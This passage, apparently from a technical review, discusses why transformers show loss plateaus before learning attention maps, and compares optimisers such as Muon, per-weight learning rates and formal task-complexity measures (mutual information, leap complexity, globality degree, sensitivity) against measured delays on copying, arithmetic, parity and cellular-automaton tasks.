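Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It splits the matrix of averaged gradients into directions of different strengths and then gives them all the same strength, so learning along weak directions no longer lags behind learning along strong ones.

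Dragutinović and colleagues analysed a simplified version of Muon on the same linear-attention problem that gave the plateau formula $1/(\lambda^2\varepsilon)$ for gradient flow. With simplified Muon, all the heads grow together, and the network no longer slows down near a saddle point before learning each one. With a very long context, the time to learn a direction of strength $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$ and hardly depends on the starting size $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small.

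Under simplified Muon with $\lambda = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each weight grows at a steady rate. Halfway through, the weights have reached about half their final size, their product is about an eighth of its final value, and the loss has fallen by nearly a quarter. Under gradient flow, nearly all of this growth comes at the end of the plateau. A direction half as strong takes 1.26 times as long to learn under simplified Muon, compared with four times under gradient flow.

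The analysis assumes linear attention and weights already aligned with the directions in the data, and it leaves out the noise from small-batch training. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) reports that this noise restores Muon's tendency to learn simpler parts of a solution first, so the waits between heads might also return.

Experiments with Muon on modular arithmetic give mixed results. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, measured how long a one-layer transformer took to reach 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers. On addition, Muon needed about 1,860 steps and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, about 2,370. At three times the learning rate, the gap disappeared. On subtraction, Muon succeeded in four of five runs and needed about 8,900 steps in those four, compared with about 5,900 for AdamW.

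These experiments measure grokking on a fixed dataset. The two numbers are always in the same positions, so the network has little to learn about where to attend. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence about how Muon would affect a plateau caused by an attention map that forms slowly.

A faster optimiser may also lead to a different solution. Dragutinović and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, almost as well as in steps of 2, but the one trained with Muon could not. The SGD network relied mostly on one head, while the Muon network used both heads more evenly. A difference in training time between optimisers can therefore partly reflect a difference in what the networks learned.

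### Faster learning for the query-key weights

If slow query-key learning causes the delay, one remedy is to raise the learning rate for those weights alone. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) multiplied this rate by 20, 30 or 100 on three language tasks. They measured how sharply the trained networks attended to relevant words, but not plateau length.

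In a subject-verb agreement task, attention became much sharper while accuracy barely changed. The share of examples with most of the attention on relevant words rose from 42 to 77 per cent, and test accuracy rose from 92.4 to 93.4 per cent.

They explain this with a simplified one-layer model. Before attention saturates, the output-value weights grow roughly as $\log t$, where $t$ is training time. The query-key weights grow roughly as

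$$\frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}} (\log t)^2$$

where $\eta_{QK}$ and $\eta_{OV}$ are the two learning rates. With a low ratio, the output-value weights solve the task before attention has become sharp, and there is then little reason for it to sharpen further.

In the simplified model, the loss can reach zero with almost uniform attention, because the relevant words still affect the average. But a network can't solve the moving-window sum from such an average, so it needs a good attention map however good its output-value weights are.

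The toy model of Zucchet and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a higher query-key rate might do to a plateau. Giving its attention logits and output weights separate learning rates changes the earlier estimate to

$$t_{\text{plateau}} \approx \frac{1.25\,\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{\eta_{QK}\,\eta_{OV}}}$$

Raising the learning rate $\eta_{QK}$ a hundredfold would shorten the plateau only tenfold, because the delay also depends on how fast the output weights train. The gain could be even smaller in a real transformer, since high learning rates can make training unstable.

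Hoffmann and colleagues tried rescaling the gradients, which is similar to raising the query-key learning rate. This reduced the average wait from 207 to 119 epochs on their main task but failed on the harder task, which suggests that faster query-key learning helps only when the gradients point towards the right tokens.

### Complexity relative to a model

The simplest way to connect delay with complexity would be to give each task a single complexity score $K$ and each model a speed factor $c$:

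$$t_{\text{plateau}}(\text{task}, \text{model}) = c(\text{model}) \times K(\text{task})$$

Changing the model does not change the delay by the same factor on every task. MLP-Mixer is much faster than a transformer on the linear-map task but does worse on cellular automata. Adding layers also has opposite effects on the two tasks. Context length affects the delay differently under SGD and Adam, so even the relative delay of two versions of one task can depend on the optimiser.

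A weaker rule might still hold, in which the order of tasks by delay is the same for every model but the gaps between them vary. Baherwani and colleagues mostly compare models within each task instead of timing both tasks against a common threshold, so their results don't settle this.

Any such ranking must also account for runs that never succeed. In the image task, averaging only the seven successful runs of the unmodified network makes the typical wait look shorter than it was. Comparing the share of runs that succeed by a given step would be fairer.

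A useful measure of complexity would have to account for how easily the architecture can represent the attention map. A transformer can represent the cellular-automaton map as one rule about relative position, but the linear-map task requires a separate list of positions for every output. For MLP-Mixer, both maps are lists of positions. The same task's attention map can therefore be simple for one network and complicated for another.

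## Formal measures of task complexity and what each predicts

We can measure a task's difficulty without training a network on it. Some measures are based on how much a subset of the input reveals about the answer. Others are based on how complicated the rule is, or whether a transformer could carry it out. These measures often rank tasks differently, partly because researchers designed them to predict different things.

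### How much one token reveals

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a token $X$ and an answer $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$, the entropy, is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the token, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty afterwards. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A choice among 16 equally likely values has an entropy of ln 16, or about 2.77 nats.

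Suppose a network has to copy a list of random numbers from 1 to 16. The uncertainty about an output is 2.77 nats before the network reads the right token and zero afterwards, so that one token provides 2.77 nats of information.

In the moving-window sum, nearly every output depends on two numbers, which form 256 equally likely pairs. The remainder 0 comes from 16 of these pairs (1 and 16, 2 and 15, and so on), and each of the remainders 1 to 16 comes from 15 pairs. The entropy of the answer is therefore

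$$H(Y) = \frac{16}{256}\ln\frac{256}{16} + 16 \times \frac{15}{256}\ln\frac{256}{15} \approx 2.83$$

Knowing one of the two numbers still leaves 16 equally likely answers, an uncertainty of ln 16, or 2.77 nats. This is about 0.06 nats less than the uncertainty when neither number is known.

The other number then provides the remaining 2.77 nats, the same amount as the whole answer in the copying task. The first number provides 0.06 nats only because Gopalani and Hu left 0 out of the inputs. If the inputs ran from 0 to 16, all 17 remainders would be equally likely whatever the first number was, so one number alone would give no information about the answer.

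This could explain why copying has a much shorter plateau than the moving-window sum, since training does little to shift attention towards a token that barely predicts the answer. But the link to plateau length is inferred, not measured.

The inference has some theoretical support from Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*. In their task, most tokens are drawn at random with probabilities that depend on one earlier token, the parent. Each position's parent is in the same place in every sequence, but the probabilities change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to learn where the parents are. For a simplified two-layer transformer, they proved that the gradient of the first attention layer contains a version of the mutual information between each pair of tokens:

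$$I_{\chi^2}(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} \frac{p(x,y)^2}{p(x)\,p(y)} - 1$$

A token can't share more information with a distant ancestor than with its own parent, so the largest entries of the gradient correspond to the parents. This measure of information is 15 for the right token in copying, but only 1/16, or 240 times smaller, for either number of the pair in the moving-window sum.

The proof requires each token to have at most one parent, so it doesn't cover sums of two numbers. *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information* (2025) tests the role of information more directly by keeping the pattern of parents fixed and changing only the probabilities. Attention reached a set accuracy sooner when the gap in mutual information was larger. The correct map stayed the same, so the speed-up can't have come from an easier map.

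A similar pattern appears when transformers learn addition. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that they learn the digits of the sum from highest to lowest. Each sharp fall in training loss coincides with the point at which the model's output for a digit shares as much information with the input digit as the correct output does. For the lower digits, this shared information is calculated with the carry between columns taken as known. Without the carry, one input digit would reveal almost nothing about the corresponding output digit, much as in a sum modulo 17. The timing is only a correlation, but it suggests that shared information is worth tracking.

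### Why more information need not mean faster learning

Mutual information is probably a poor predictor of how long the plateau lasts. In copying, the correct token provides 2.77 nats regardless of input length, but longer contexts usually lengthened the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. Mutual information is also the same for copying and a fixed rearrangement, yet Snell and colleagues' model learned one and failed on the other.

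*Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* gives a further reason, using a very simple model that predicts one token from another. The model is a table with one logit for each pair of tokens, trained with Adam. The number of steps needed to learn one entry is roughly

$$t \approx \frac{D\,\sigma}{\eta\,|\mu|\sqrt{B}}$$

Here $D$ is how far the logit must move, $\mu$ is its average gradient, $\sigma$ is the noise in that gradient, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $B$ is the batch size. When the grammar is dense, meaning that each symbol can expand in many ways, two tokens are only weakly correlated. A weaker correlation shrinks $\mu$, but it also requires a smaller change in the logit, so $D$ shrinks by the same factor. The two effects cancel, and learning time depends mainly on vocabulary size.

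This cancellation might not happen when the network has to learn where to attend. In the moving-window sum, the signal for attending to one number is weak, but attention still has to move all the way to that number. The table of logits has no attention, so it can't show whether the cancellation would happen in this case.

The single-token figures, 2.77 nats for copying and 0.06 for the moving-window sum, also overstate the gap between the two tasks for a network whose attention is still uniform. Such a network receives an average over the input, which can reveal at most which numbers are in the input and how often each occurs. That information provides about 0.55 nats about each output in copying and less than 0.1 nats in the moving-window sum.

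### Parity and the search for a hidden subset

In the parity task, the network sees $n$ random bits, each written as 1 or −1, and has to predict the product of $k$ of them without being told which ones. This product is the parity of the $k$ bits, and knowing only some of them doesn't help predict it.

Suppose the answer depends on three bits out of 16. Someone who knows two of them still can't predict the answer any better than by tossing a coin, because the third bit is equally likely to leave the product as it is or to flip its sign. The same is true of any guess that misses a relevant bit or includes an irrelevant one. If $\chi_S(x)$ is the product of the bits in a set $S$, then

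$$\mathbb{E}\big[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_{S'}(x)\big] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S = S' \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A guess with two of the three bits right therefore matches the correct answers no more often than a guess with none right. A learner that checks one subset at a time gets no hint that it is close. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and about 601 million ways to choose 16 out of 32. (The linear-map task of Baherwani and colleagues asks for parities of this kind.)

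Each example rules out about half of the wrong subsets, so 15 examples would nearly always be enough to identify the right three bits out of 16. The difficulty is in finding them by following averages, as gradient descent does. Theorists study this with the statistical query model, in which a learner never sees individual examples. It can only ask for the average of some quantity over the data, and each answer has a small error. In this model, the number of queries needed to find $k$ relevant bits among $n$ grows at least in proportion to $n^k$.

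Other methods can avoid this $n^k$ scaling. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving a system of linear equations, treats each example as an equation and finds the relevant bits quickly when the answers contain no errors. So the scaling comes from combining parity with a learner that relies on averages.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, showed that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They trained many kinds of network, including transformers, on parities of $k$ bits out of $n$, with $k$ from 2 to 4 and $n$ from 10 to 30. The number of training steps needed grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$. Error usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Transformers were less reliable than most of the other networks and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

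The networks weren't searching at random. A random search sometimes succeeds almost immediately, but Barak and colleagues saw no early success in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights, not on which examples were used for training.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning: SGD Learns Parities Near the Computational Limit" reports that gradient descent makes steady progress during the plateau. The response of a network with random weights contains small amounts of many different products of input bits, so training doesn't have to test one subset at a time. These products give the weights on relevant bits a slightly larger average gradient than the others, and training gradually amplifies the difference. The signal shrinks quickly as the number of relevant bits, $k$, grows. For a typical network with $d$ inputs, the gradient is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ for relevant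 bits and $d^{-(k+1)/2}$ for the rest. With 16 inputs, these values are 1/16 and 1/256 for three relevant bits, and 1/256 and 1/4,096 for five.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares parity with two other functions in a lookup task. The networks received a list of bits and two or three positions in the list, and had to look up the bits at those positions and combine them. The answer was whether all of those bits were 1, whether any of them was 1, or their parity. All three functions need the same attention map. But with two fair random bits, either bit alone gives about 0.22 nats of information about whether both are 1, and none about their parity.

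A four-layer transformer learned the all-or-any version up to a maximum list length of 16 to 64 bits, depending on the variant, and more data seemed to help with longer lists. It never learned the parity version, although it could look up a single bit at every list length and learn the parity of a few bits in fixed positions. So the difficulty came from having to learn lookup and parity together. This fits the idea that what a network does with tokens affects how easily it learns which ones to attend to. But the experiment compared accuracy after the same number of steps in every run, so it doesn't show how long the parity version would have taken.

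### Leap complexity

Many tasks lie between copying, where one token determines the answer, and parity, where knowing only some of the relevant tokens doesn't help. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) proposed a measure for these tasks, leap complexity, in *SGD learning on neural networks*.

It relies on the fact that we can write any function of ±1 bits as a sum of products of bits, each with its own coefficient. We then put the products in an order and count how many new bits each one introduces. The leap is the largest of these counts, in the order that makes it as small as possible. If the products use the sets of bits $S_1, \dots, S_m$, then

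$$\text{Leap}(f) = \min_{\pi}\ \max_{i}\ \Big|\, S_{\pi(i)} \setminus \big(S_{\pi(1)} \cup \dots \cup S_{\pi(i-1)}\big) \Big|$$

where $\pi$ is the order. Consider two functions of the same four bits:

$$f = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4, \qquad g = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

Each product in $f$ adds one new bit, so $f$ has a leap of 1. The only product in $g$ introduces all four bits at once, so $g$ has a leap of 4. Although $f$ has the longer formula, a network can learn it much faster than $g$. It can learn to use $z_1$ first, because $z_1$ alone predicts part of the answer. Once it uses $z_1$, it can learn to use $z_2$ through the product $z_1z_2$, and so on.

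Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for a target with leap $L$ among $d$ inputs, the number of steps of stochastic gradient descent grows as

$$d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs, that gives a scale of about 100 steps for $f$ and a million for $g$. Adding the single term $z_1z_2$ to $g$ would lower its leap to 2 and bring the scale back to about 100 steps. These numbers ignore constants, so they are useful for comparing tasks but not for predicting the step at which the loss will drop.

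The measure also predicts the shape of the loss curve. In one experiment with 100 inputs, the target was the sum of a single bit and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss fell in four stages. It plateaued before the leaps of four, four and five new bits, and the last plateau was the longest.

Abbe and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs, training the first layer before the second. They also showed that when the target is a single product and the first layer stops training too early, no second layer can approximate the target. The first layer has to find the relevant inputs, much as attention does in a transformer.

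Leap complexity mainly measures the time needed to find the inputs that matter. Abbe and colleagues point out that a network can use simple terms to find all the relevant bits quickly and still have to compute a large parity of those bits, which may be hard by itself. This resembles the difference between learning an attention map and learning what to do with the tokens it selects.

The measure doesn't easily apply to the question that Gopalani and Hu left open. It covers fully connected networks, which have no attention, and inputs that are bits or normally distributed numbers. For the moving-window sum with 0 allowed as an input, the network has to find two numbers at once, so extending the measure loosely would give this task a leap of 2, compared with 1 for copying. But the conjectured number of steps is proportional to $d$ for both tasks, up to logarithmic factors, so the measure wouldn't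 explain why one plateau is much longer.

With the inputs that Gopalani and Hu used, one number gives 0.06 nats of information, and the same extension would lower the leap to 1. Leap complexity depends on which products have non-zero coefficients, not on the size of those coefficients. A very weak hint therefore counts as much as a strong one, although a network might take far longer to learn from the weak one.

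### Globality degree

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, designed a measure specifically for transformers. The globality degree of a task is the smallest number of tokens that reveal something about the answer when the learner also knows the histogram, meaning how often each token occurs in the input. In symbols, it is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

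$$I\big(X[S], \hat P_X;\, Y\big) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$, where $X[S]$ are the tokens at those positions, $\hat P_X$ is the histogram and $n$ is the length of the input. The threshold allows the information to shrink as the input gets longer, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than a power of $n$.

Including the histogram makes sense for a transformer because uniform attention provides something close to it from the start. According to Abbe and colleagues, a parity of $k$ bits has globality degree $k$ if $k$ is at most half of $n$.

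They conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to do better than chance if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Their main example is the cycle task. The input lists the links between $2n$ points, which form either one ring or two separate rings of $n$ points each. The transformer must decide whether two marked points are connected. Any $n-1$ links look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $n$.

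Abbe and colleagues trained transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task. Learning time rose steeply with $n$, and the smallest model failed at $n = 7$ and above, even after 100,000 steps of 512 new examples each.

The same question is much easier on other data. A transformer reached over 80 per cent accuracy in about 2,000 steps when 24 links were placed at random among 24 points. It seems to have used the number of links at each point as a shortcut, since points with many links are more likely to be connected. So the globality degree depends on how the examples are drawn as well as on the rule.

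Abbe and colleagues have proved only the negative half of the conjecture, and only for one variant of the cycle task. The parity of all the input bits casts doubt on the other half. The histogram shows how many bits are −1, which determines the parity, so the task has the lowest possible globality degree. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that the conjecture therefore makes this task look easier than the paper's own results do. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, a transformer couldn't even fit its training data for the parity of eight bits, where its accuracy stayed between 50 and 59 per cent. This isn't a strict counterexample, because they used a causal transformer with a particular position encoding, while the conjecture concerns randomly initialised transformers that read in both directions.

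To compute the parity of all the bits, the network doesn't have to find a hidden subset, because every bit matters and uniform attention already supplies their average. The failure on this task is therefore unlikely to come from a slow search for the right positions. The harder part may be turning a count into "odd" or "even".

Globality is too coarse to predict whether copying or the moving-window sum has the longer plateau. In both tasks, one token gives some information about the answer, and the amount doesn't shrink as the input gets longer. Both therefore have the lowest possible globality degree, and the conjecture implies that a transformer can make progress on both efficiently.

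Intermediate answers can lower the globality degree. If the network writes out the running product after each bit, every step of a parity depends on two tokens, the previous product and the next bit. For the cycle task, tracing the path one point at a time lowers the degree from at least $n$ to 3, and a transformer trained on such paths learned the task easily. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that extra space for writing doesn't help unless training also shows the network what to write there.

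### Composition and easy-to-hard training

Data that include easier versions of a task can have a similar effect. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied this with a task called $k$-fold composition, a chain of lookups. It uses $k$ tables that appear in the input and $k$ hidden tables that the network has to learn. Each table is a permutation, which matches every item from 1 to $N$ with a different item. If $\sigma_i$ are the tables in the input and $\pi_i$ the hidden ones, the answer for a starting item $x$ is

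$$f(\sigma, x) = (\sigma_k \circ \pi_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma_1 \circ \pi_1)(x)$$

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and we start from item 1. The first hidden table sends 1 to 4, and the first input table sends 4 to 2. The second hidden table then sends 2 to 5, and the second input table sends 5 to 3, so the answer is 3.

A transformer with about $\log_2 k$ layers can represent this rule exactly, because each layer can join two chains into one that is twice as long. But Wang and colleagues proved that any statistical query learner trained only on complete chains needs either at least $N^{ck}$ queries, for some constant $c$, or answers so precise that estimating them would take a comparable number of examples. Doubling the length of the chain squares this number. In principle, roughly $kN$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables. As with parity, learning is hard because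 a partly correct solution is almost uncorrelated with the answer.

Training on short chains first avoids the exponential growth. The network sees chains of length one, then two, then four, and so on up to $k$. The number of examples it needs then grows only polynomially in $k$ and $N$, at most about $k^4N^6$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The curriculum turns a search with no partial credit into a series of lookups, in each of which one position reveals the whole answer. For a chain of length one, a single input token contains the answer. Averaged over many random inputs, the gradient for every other position cancels, leaving only the gradient toward the correct one. After the first layer has learned this lookup, a chain of length two becomes another lookup, because one position now holds the result of each half.

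Mixing chains of all these lengths from the start also works. While one layer's attention is uniform, its output gives the next layer no useful signal. In the idealised case of unlimited data, the next layer's query-key gradient is then zero. The layers therefore learn in order even when the examples are unordered. In an experiment, a standard transformer trained with Adam learned chains of length four from a mixture of lengths one, two and four, but not from chains of length four alone.

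The proof doesn't cover how the output-value weights are learned, because Wang and colleagues fixed them in each layer in the form that the finished solution needs. The fixed weights don't reveal the hidden tables, but they let the query-key weights receive a useful signal from the first step. A network trained from scratch has to learn both sets of weights. Wang and colleagues show that if the output-value weights start at zero, their average gradient is also zero, and suggest that learning them would need a different starting point or different data. The theorem therefore shows that easier examples can remove the exponential search, but not how long learning the output-value weights would delay attention.

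This also makes it harder to describe a rule's complexity apart from its training data. Adding the short chains leaves the final task unchanged but reduces the training needed to learn it from exponential to polynomial. A task that seems complex might have a short plateau if its training data include simpler versions of the same steps.

### Sensitivity and program length

Another measure counts how easily the answer changes. The average sensitivity of a function of $n$ random bits is the expected number of bits that would change the answer if flipped one at a time:

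$$\text{as}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\#\{i : f(x) \ne f(x^{\oplus i})\}\,\big]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is the input with bit $i$ flipped. For a parity of all $n$ bits, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$. Altabaa and colleagues describe an argument by Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin that highly sensitive functions are hard for transformers to learn. A transformer that computes such a function must also be very sensitive to small changes in its weights. Good solutions then lie in narrow, isolated regions of the loss landscape, which are hard to reach by gradient descent.

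We can compare these measures on four tasks with 15 random bits, where each has an exact value or a straightforward one.

| Task | Information from one relevant bit (nats) | Leap | Globality degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 0.69 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority of all 15 bits | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity of all 15 bits | 0 | 15 | 1 | 15 |

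The measures disagree most in the last three rows. Parity of all the bits is by far the hardest task by leap and sensitivity but among the easiest by globality. Majority and parity of three bits are almost equally sensitive, but a network can learn majority gradually because each bit alone gives weak evidence of the answer, which is not true of parity.

The results of Altabaa and colleagues fit leap complexity better than either of the other two measures. Their transformer learned majority at every input length up to 256 bits but never learned the parity of all the bits. It could learn the parity of a small hidden set of bits, but for inputs of 64 bits or more, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. These results cover so few tasks that they are mild support at best. The theory of leap complexity also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as the input grows.

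Program length is closer to what people usually mean when they call a rule complicated. RASP is a programming language whose basic operations correspond to things that transformers can do, and RASP-L is a restricted version of it. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that transformers can extend a rule to inputs longer than those in training if the rule has a sufficiently simple RASP-L program, as Davidovich and Ringel (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*.

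The conjecture concerns extrapolation, and a short program can still take a long time to find. Multiplying three bits in known positions takes a very short program, but a network has to discover which three bits to multiply. Davidovich and Ringel give the parity of a few hidden bits as an example of a function that is hard to learn but easy to compute. Program length also barely distinguishes copying from the moving-window sum, which needs only one more lookup and one addition.

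### What a transformer can express and what it learns

Davidovich and Ringel's own measure concerns extrapolation and the amount of computation needed to run a trained network. By their definition, a transformer captures a task if it can learn the task on small inputs and then adapt to much larger ones with a few extra examples, whose number grows with the logarithm of the input size. They show that even infinitely wide transformers can't capture tasks whose computation grows faster than roughly the square or cube of the input length, depending on the assumptions. Their transformers captured sorting but not finding the shortest path through a graph, even though that task is within the limit.

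Altabaa and colleagues found the same gap across a wider range of theories when they compared seven theories of which tasks are easy or hard for transformers with the results of actual training. Six of the theories concern expressivity, which is whether a transformer with some setting of its weights, or a mathematical model of one, can solve a task for inputs of any length. The seventh, sensitivity, concerns learning. Across the theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than predictions that it would be easy. This makes sense because a suitable setting of the weights can exist without gradient descent finding it.

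A theory may correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. Several of the theories imply that transformers can't represent parity on long inputs. But the transformer failed to fit parity on just eight bits, which have only 256 possible inputs, so the problem there was more likely in training than in what the transformer could represent.

A simple graph task shows the difference between expressivity and trainability more clearly. The network reads a list of links and must decide whether the list contains a particular link. This is easy according to most of the theories, but small transformers failed to learn it when they received feedback only on the final answer. They could learn it when they also received feedback on every link in the list. The extra feedback didn't change what the transformers could express, so a measure of expressivity would give the task the same score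 in both cases.

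## Measured delays on tasks of different complexity

To test a measure of complexity against real delays, we need plateau lengths for several tasks learned by the same network. Few experiments provide them, and hardly any of these varied only the task's complexity.

### Copying, reversing and summing

In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, repeating one number sixteen times produced no plateau in the loss, and copying a list of sixteen numbers produced a very brief one. The plateau was slightly longer for reversing the list and much longer for the moving-window sum. Gopalani and Hu call reversing "easier", but that doesn't explain much yet, because their only measure of ease is the plateau itself.

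The repetition task hardly tests attention. During training, the network receives the correct earlier outputs as part of its input, and it predicts each output from the position of the one before. When all sixteen outputs are the same number, the token at that position is already the answer for every output except the first. In a variant of the task, the outputs go up by one after every fourth number, as in 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6. The loss did not plateau on this variant either, although the network had to learn some addition. The previous output supplied the number to add to, so the network never had to search for it.

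Running totals have a similar shortcut. Each total is the previous total plus one new input, even though the sixteenth total depends on all sixteen inputs. The trained network appears to use this shortcut, since the attention in each row of its map is on the new input and the previous output. For a network trained this way, computing running totals and adding two neighbours are both sums of two numbers modulo 17, and both tasks have a clear plateau. A useful measure of complexity would therefore count what the network still has to find once it has the earlier outputs.

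The difference between copying and reversing is harder to explain. In both tasks, each output depends on a single input, which provides 2.77 nats, and the correct map has sixteen cells. But copying always reads from sixteen positions back, while in reversing the distance grows from 1 to 31. A fixed distance may be easier for the network to represent, but Gopalani and Hu did not test this.

The other tasks are difficult to compare with these because the networks for rearranging a list and for counting how often each number occurs had two layers instead of one.

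### Eight tasks in the same network

*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) gives step counts for a wider range of tasks. Billa trained six transformers, with between 405,000 and 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, and counted a task as learned when a transformer's accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row.

The table leaves out two of the tasks, comparing numbers and parity, because guessing already gives about 50 per cent on them.

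| Task | Steps, smallest network | Steps, largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 400 |
| Reverse five digits | 700 | 400 |
| Sort five digits | 1,100 | 500 |
| Add two two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 2,600 |
| Find the remainder after dividing by 7, 11 or 13 | 6,500 | 3,500 |
| Multiply a one-digit by a two-digit number | 6,900 | 3,400 |

This order is close to the one most people would give. It was similar in all six networks, although the last three tasks were sometimes nearly tied. So networks of different sizes may learn at different speeds but still take longest on the same tasks. All six had the same basic design, so the similarity isn't evidence about other architectures.

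Billa did not intervene on the attention maps, so the delays may not come from attention. To find a remainder, a network reads roughly the same few characters each time, and the arithmetic may well be the slow part. The multiplication results also suggest this. In the network with 7.4 million parameters, the time rose from 4,700 steps to 56,000 when both numbers had two digits, although the network had only one more digit to read. By contrast, copying eight digits never took more than 100 steps longer than copying three.

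The results also depend on the threshold. The log-probability of the correct answer passed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50 per cent. Because that factor varies so much, a different threshold could change how much longer one task seems to take than another.

### Parities of hidden bits

Baherwani and colleagues varied the attention map itself. In their linear-map task, the network sees $S$ random bits and must produce $S$ output bits. Each output is the parity of $s$ of the inputs, and a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones lists which ones:

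$$y = Ax \bmod 2$$

Every row of $A$ has exactly $s$ ones. If the first row selects bits 2, 5 and 7, and their values are 1, 0 and 1, the first output is 0. $A$ is fixed during a training run, so it is also the correct attention map.

A one-layer transformer was trained for up to 10,000 steps on every possible value of $s$, the number of input bits each output depends on. With 8 input bits, it learned the task for every $s$. With 16, it had difficulty learning the task when $s$ was about half the number of inputs. With 32, it almost never learned the task except at the extremes, $s = 1$ and $s = 32$.

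To check that attention was the obstacle, they added a constant $c$ to the attention logits wherever $A$ has a one. This multiplies the weights of the correct tokens by $e^c$ before softmax rescales all the weights to sum to one. With $S = 16$ and $s = 8$, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without this bias, but finished learning in under 1,000 steps with it.

Once attention has selected the relevant bits, the later layers only have to determine whether a count from 0 to 8 is odd or even, which the network evidently learns quickly. But parity could still be the reason the map takes so long to form, because attending to only seven of the eight bits gives predictions no better than guessing. Altabaa and colleagues' lookup task also suggests this, since the same map was learnable for one function but not for parity. Every version of the linear-map task uses parity, so the experiment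 doesn't show how hard these maps would be to learn for a function that can be predicted better than chance from only some of the bits.

The case $s = S$ is easy even though each output depends on every bit. Every row of $A$ is then all ones, so uniform attention is already correct and the network doesn't have to learn which positions to attend to.

Second, if every output is the parity of all the bits, all the outputs are the same, and the network can copy the previous one. With 32 bits, a network that guessed the first output and copied it 31 times would have an average loss of only about 0.02 nats per output, so the low loss doesn't show that the network learned the parity of 32 bits. This may be why the result seems to conflict with that of Altabaa and colleagues, whose transformer could not learn the parity of even eight bits.

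A weaker form of the shortcut exists when $s$ is slightly smaller than $S$. If each output leaves out one input bit, two neighbouring outputs differ by at most two input bits, so the network can compute one from the other and those two bits. This might help explain why dense maps are easier than half-full ones, but Baherwani and colleagues did not look for this shortcut.

### Cellular automata

In the cellular-automaton task, one short rule describes the whole attention map. The automaton is a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours, and a lookup table gives the next colour for every combination. With four colours, the table has $4^3 = 64$ entries.

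For their main experiment, Baherwani and colleagues drew 256 random tables. Each training sequence contained 16 successive rows generated from one of these tables. A four-layer transformer had to predict the cells one by one, which required inferring the table from the earlier rows.

The plateau was measured as the number of steps before the loss fell below 1.3. Guessing among four colours gives a loss of about 1.39, and the lowest possible loss is about 0.09, so the threshold marks the first sign of progress, long before the network has learned the task.

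The loss fell smoothly with short rows but plateaued with longer ones, and the length of the plateau multiplied each time the row got longer. At 512 cells, no network made any progress within 10,000 steps. When Baherwani and colleagues biased attention towards the correct three cells in the row above, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at every row length.

The number of tokens per batch was also fixed, so doubling the row length halved the number of sequences in each batch. Since each sequence uses one table, a batch also covered fewer tables, which probably made the gradients noisier. The biased runs show that a network can make progress quickly at every row length when its attention is already directed to the right positions. But noisier gradients could still slow the search for the window, so some of the longer plateau may come from having fewer sequences per batch rather than from the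 longer context.

Baherwani and colleagues varied the complexity of the rule by changing the number of tables, the number of colours, the width of the window and the number of times the table was applied between one row and the next. Most of these changes had surprisingly little effect on the length of the plateau. The exceptions were settings so hard that the network learned nothing in 10,000 steps, such as eight colours with more than two rows. They expect a more complicated rule to need more training in total, but that extra training comes after the plateau.

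The plateau was longer with two rows of 64 cells than with a few more rows, and it lengthened again as further rows made the sequence longer. Baherwani and colleagues explain that two rows show too little of the table to identify it. This is plausible early in training, but a network that had already memorised all 256 tables could in principle recognise one from a handful of cells.

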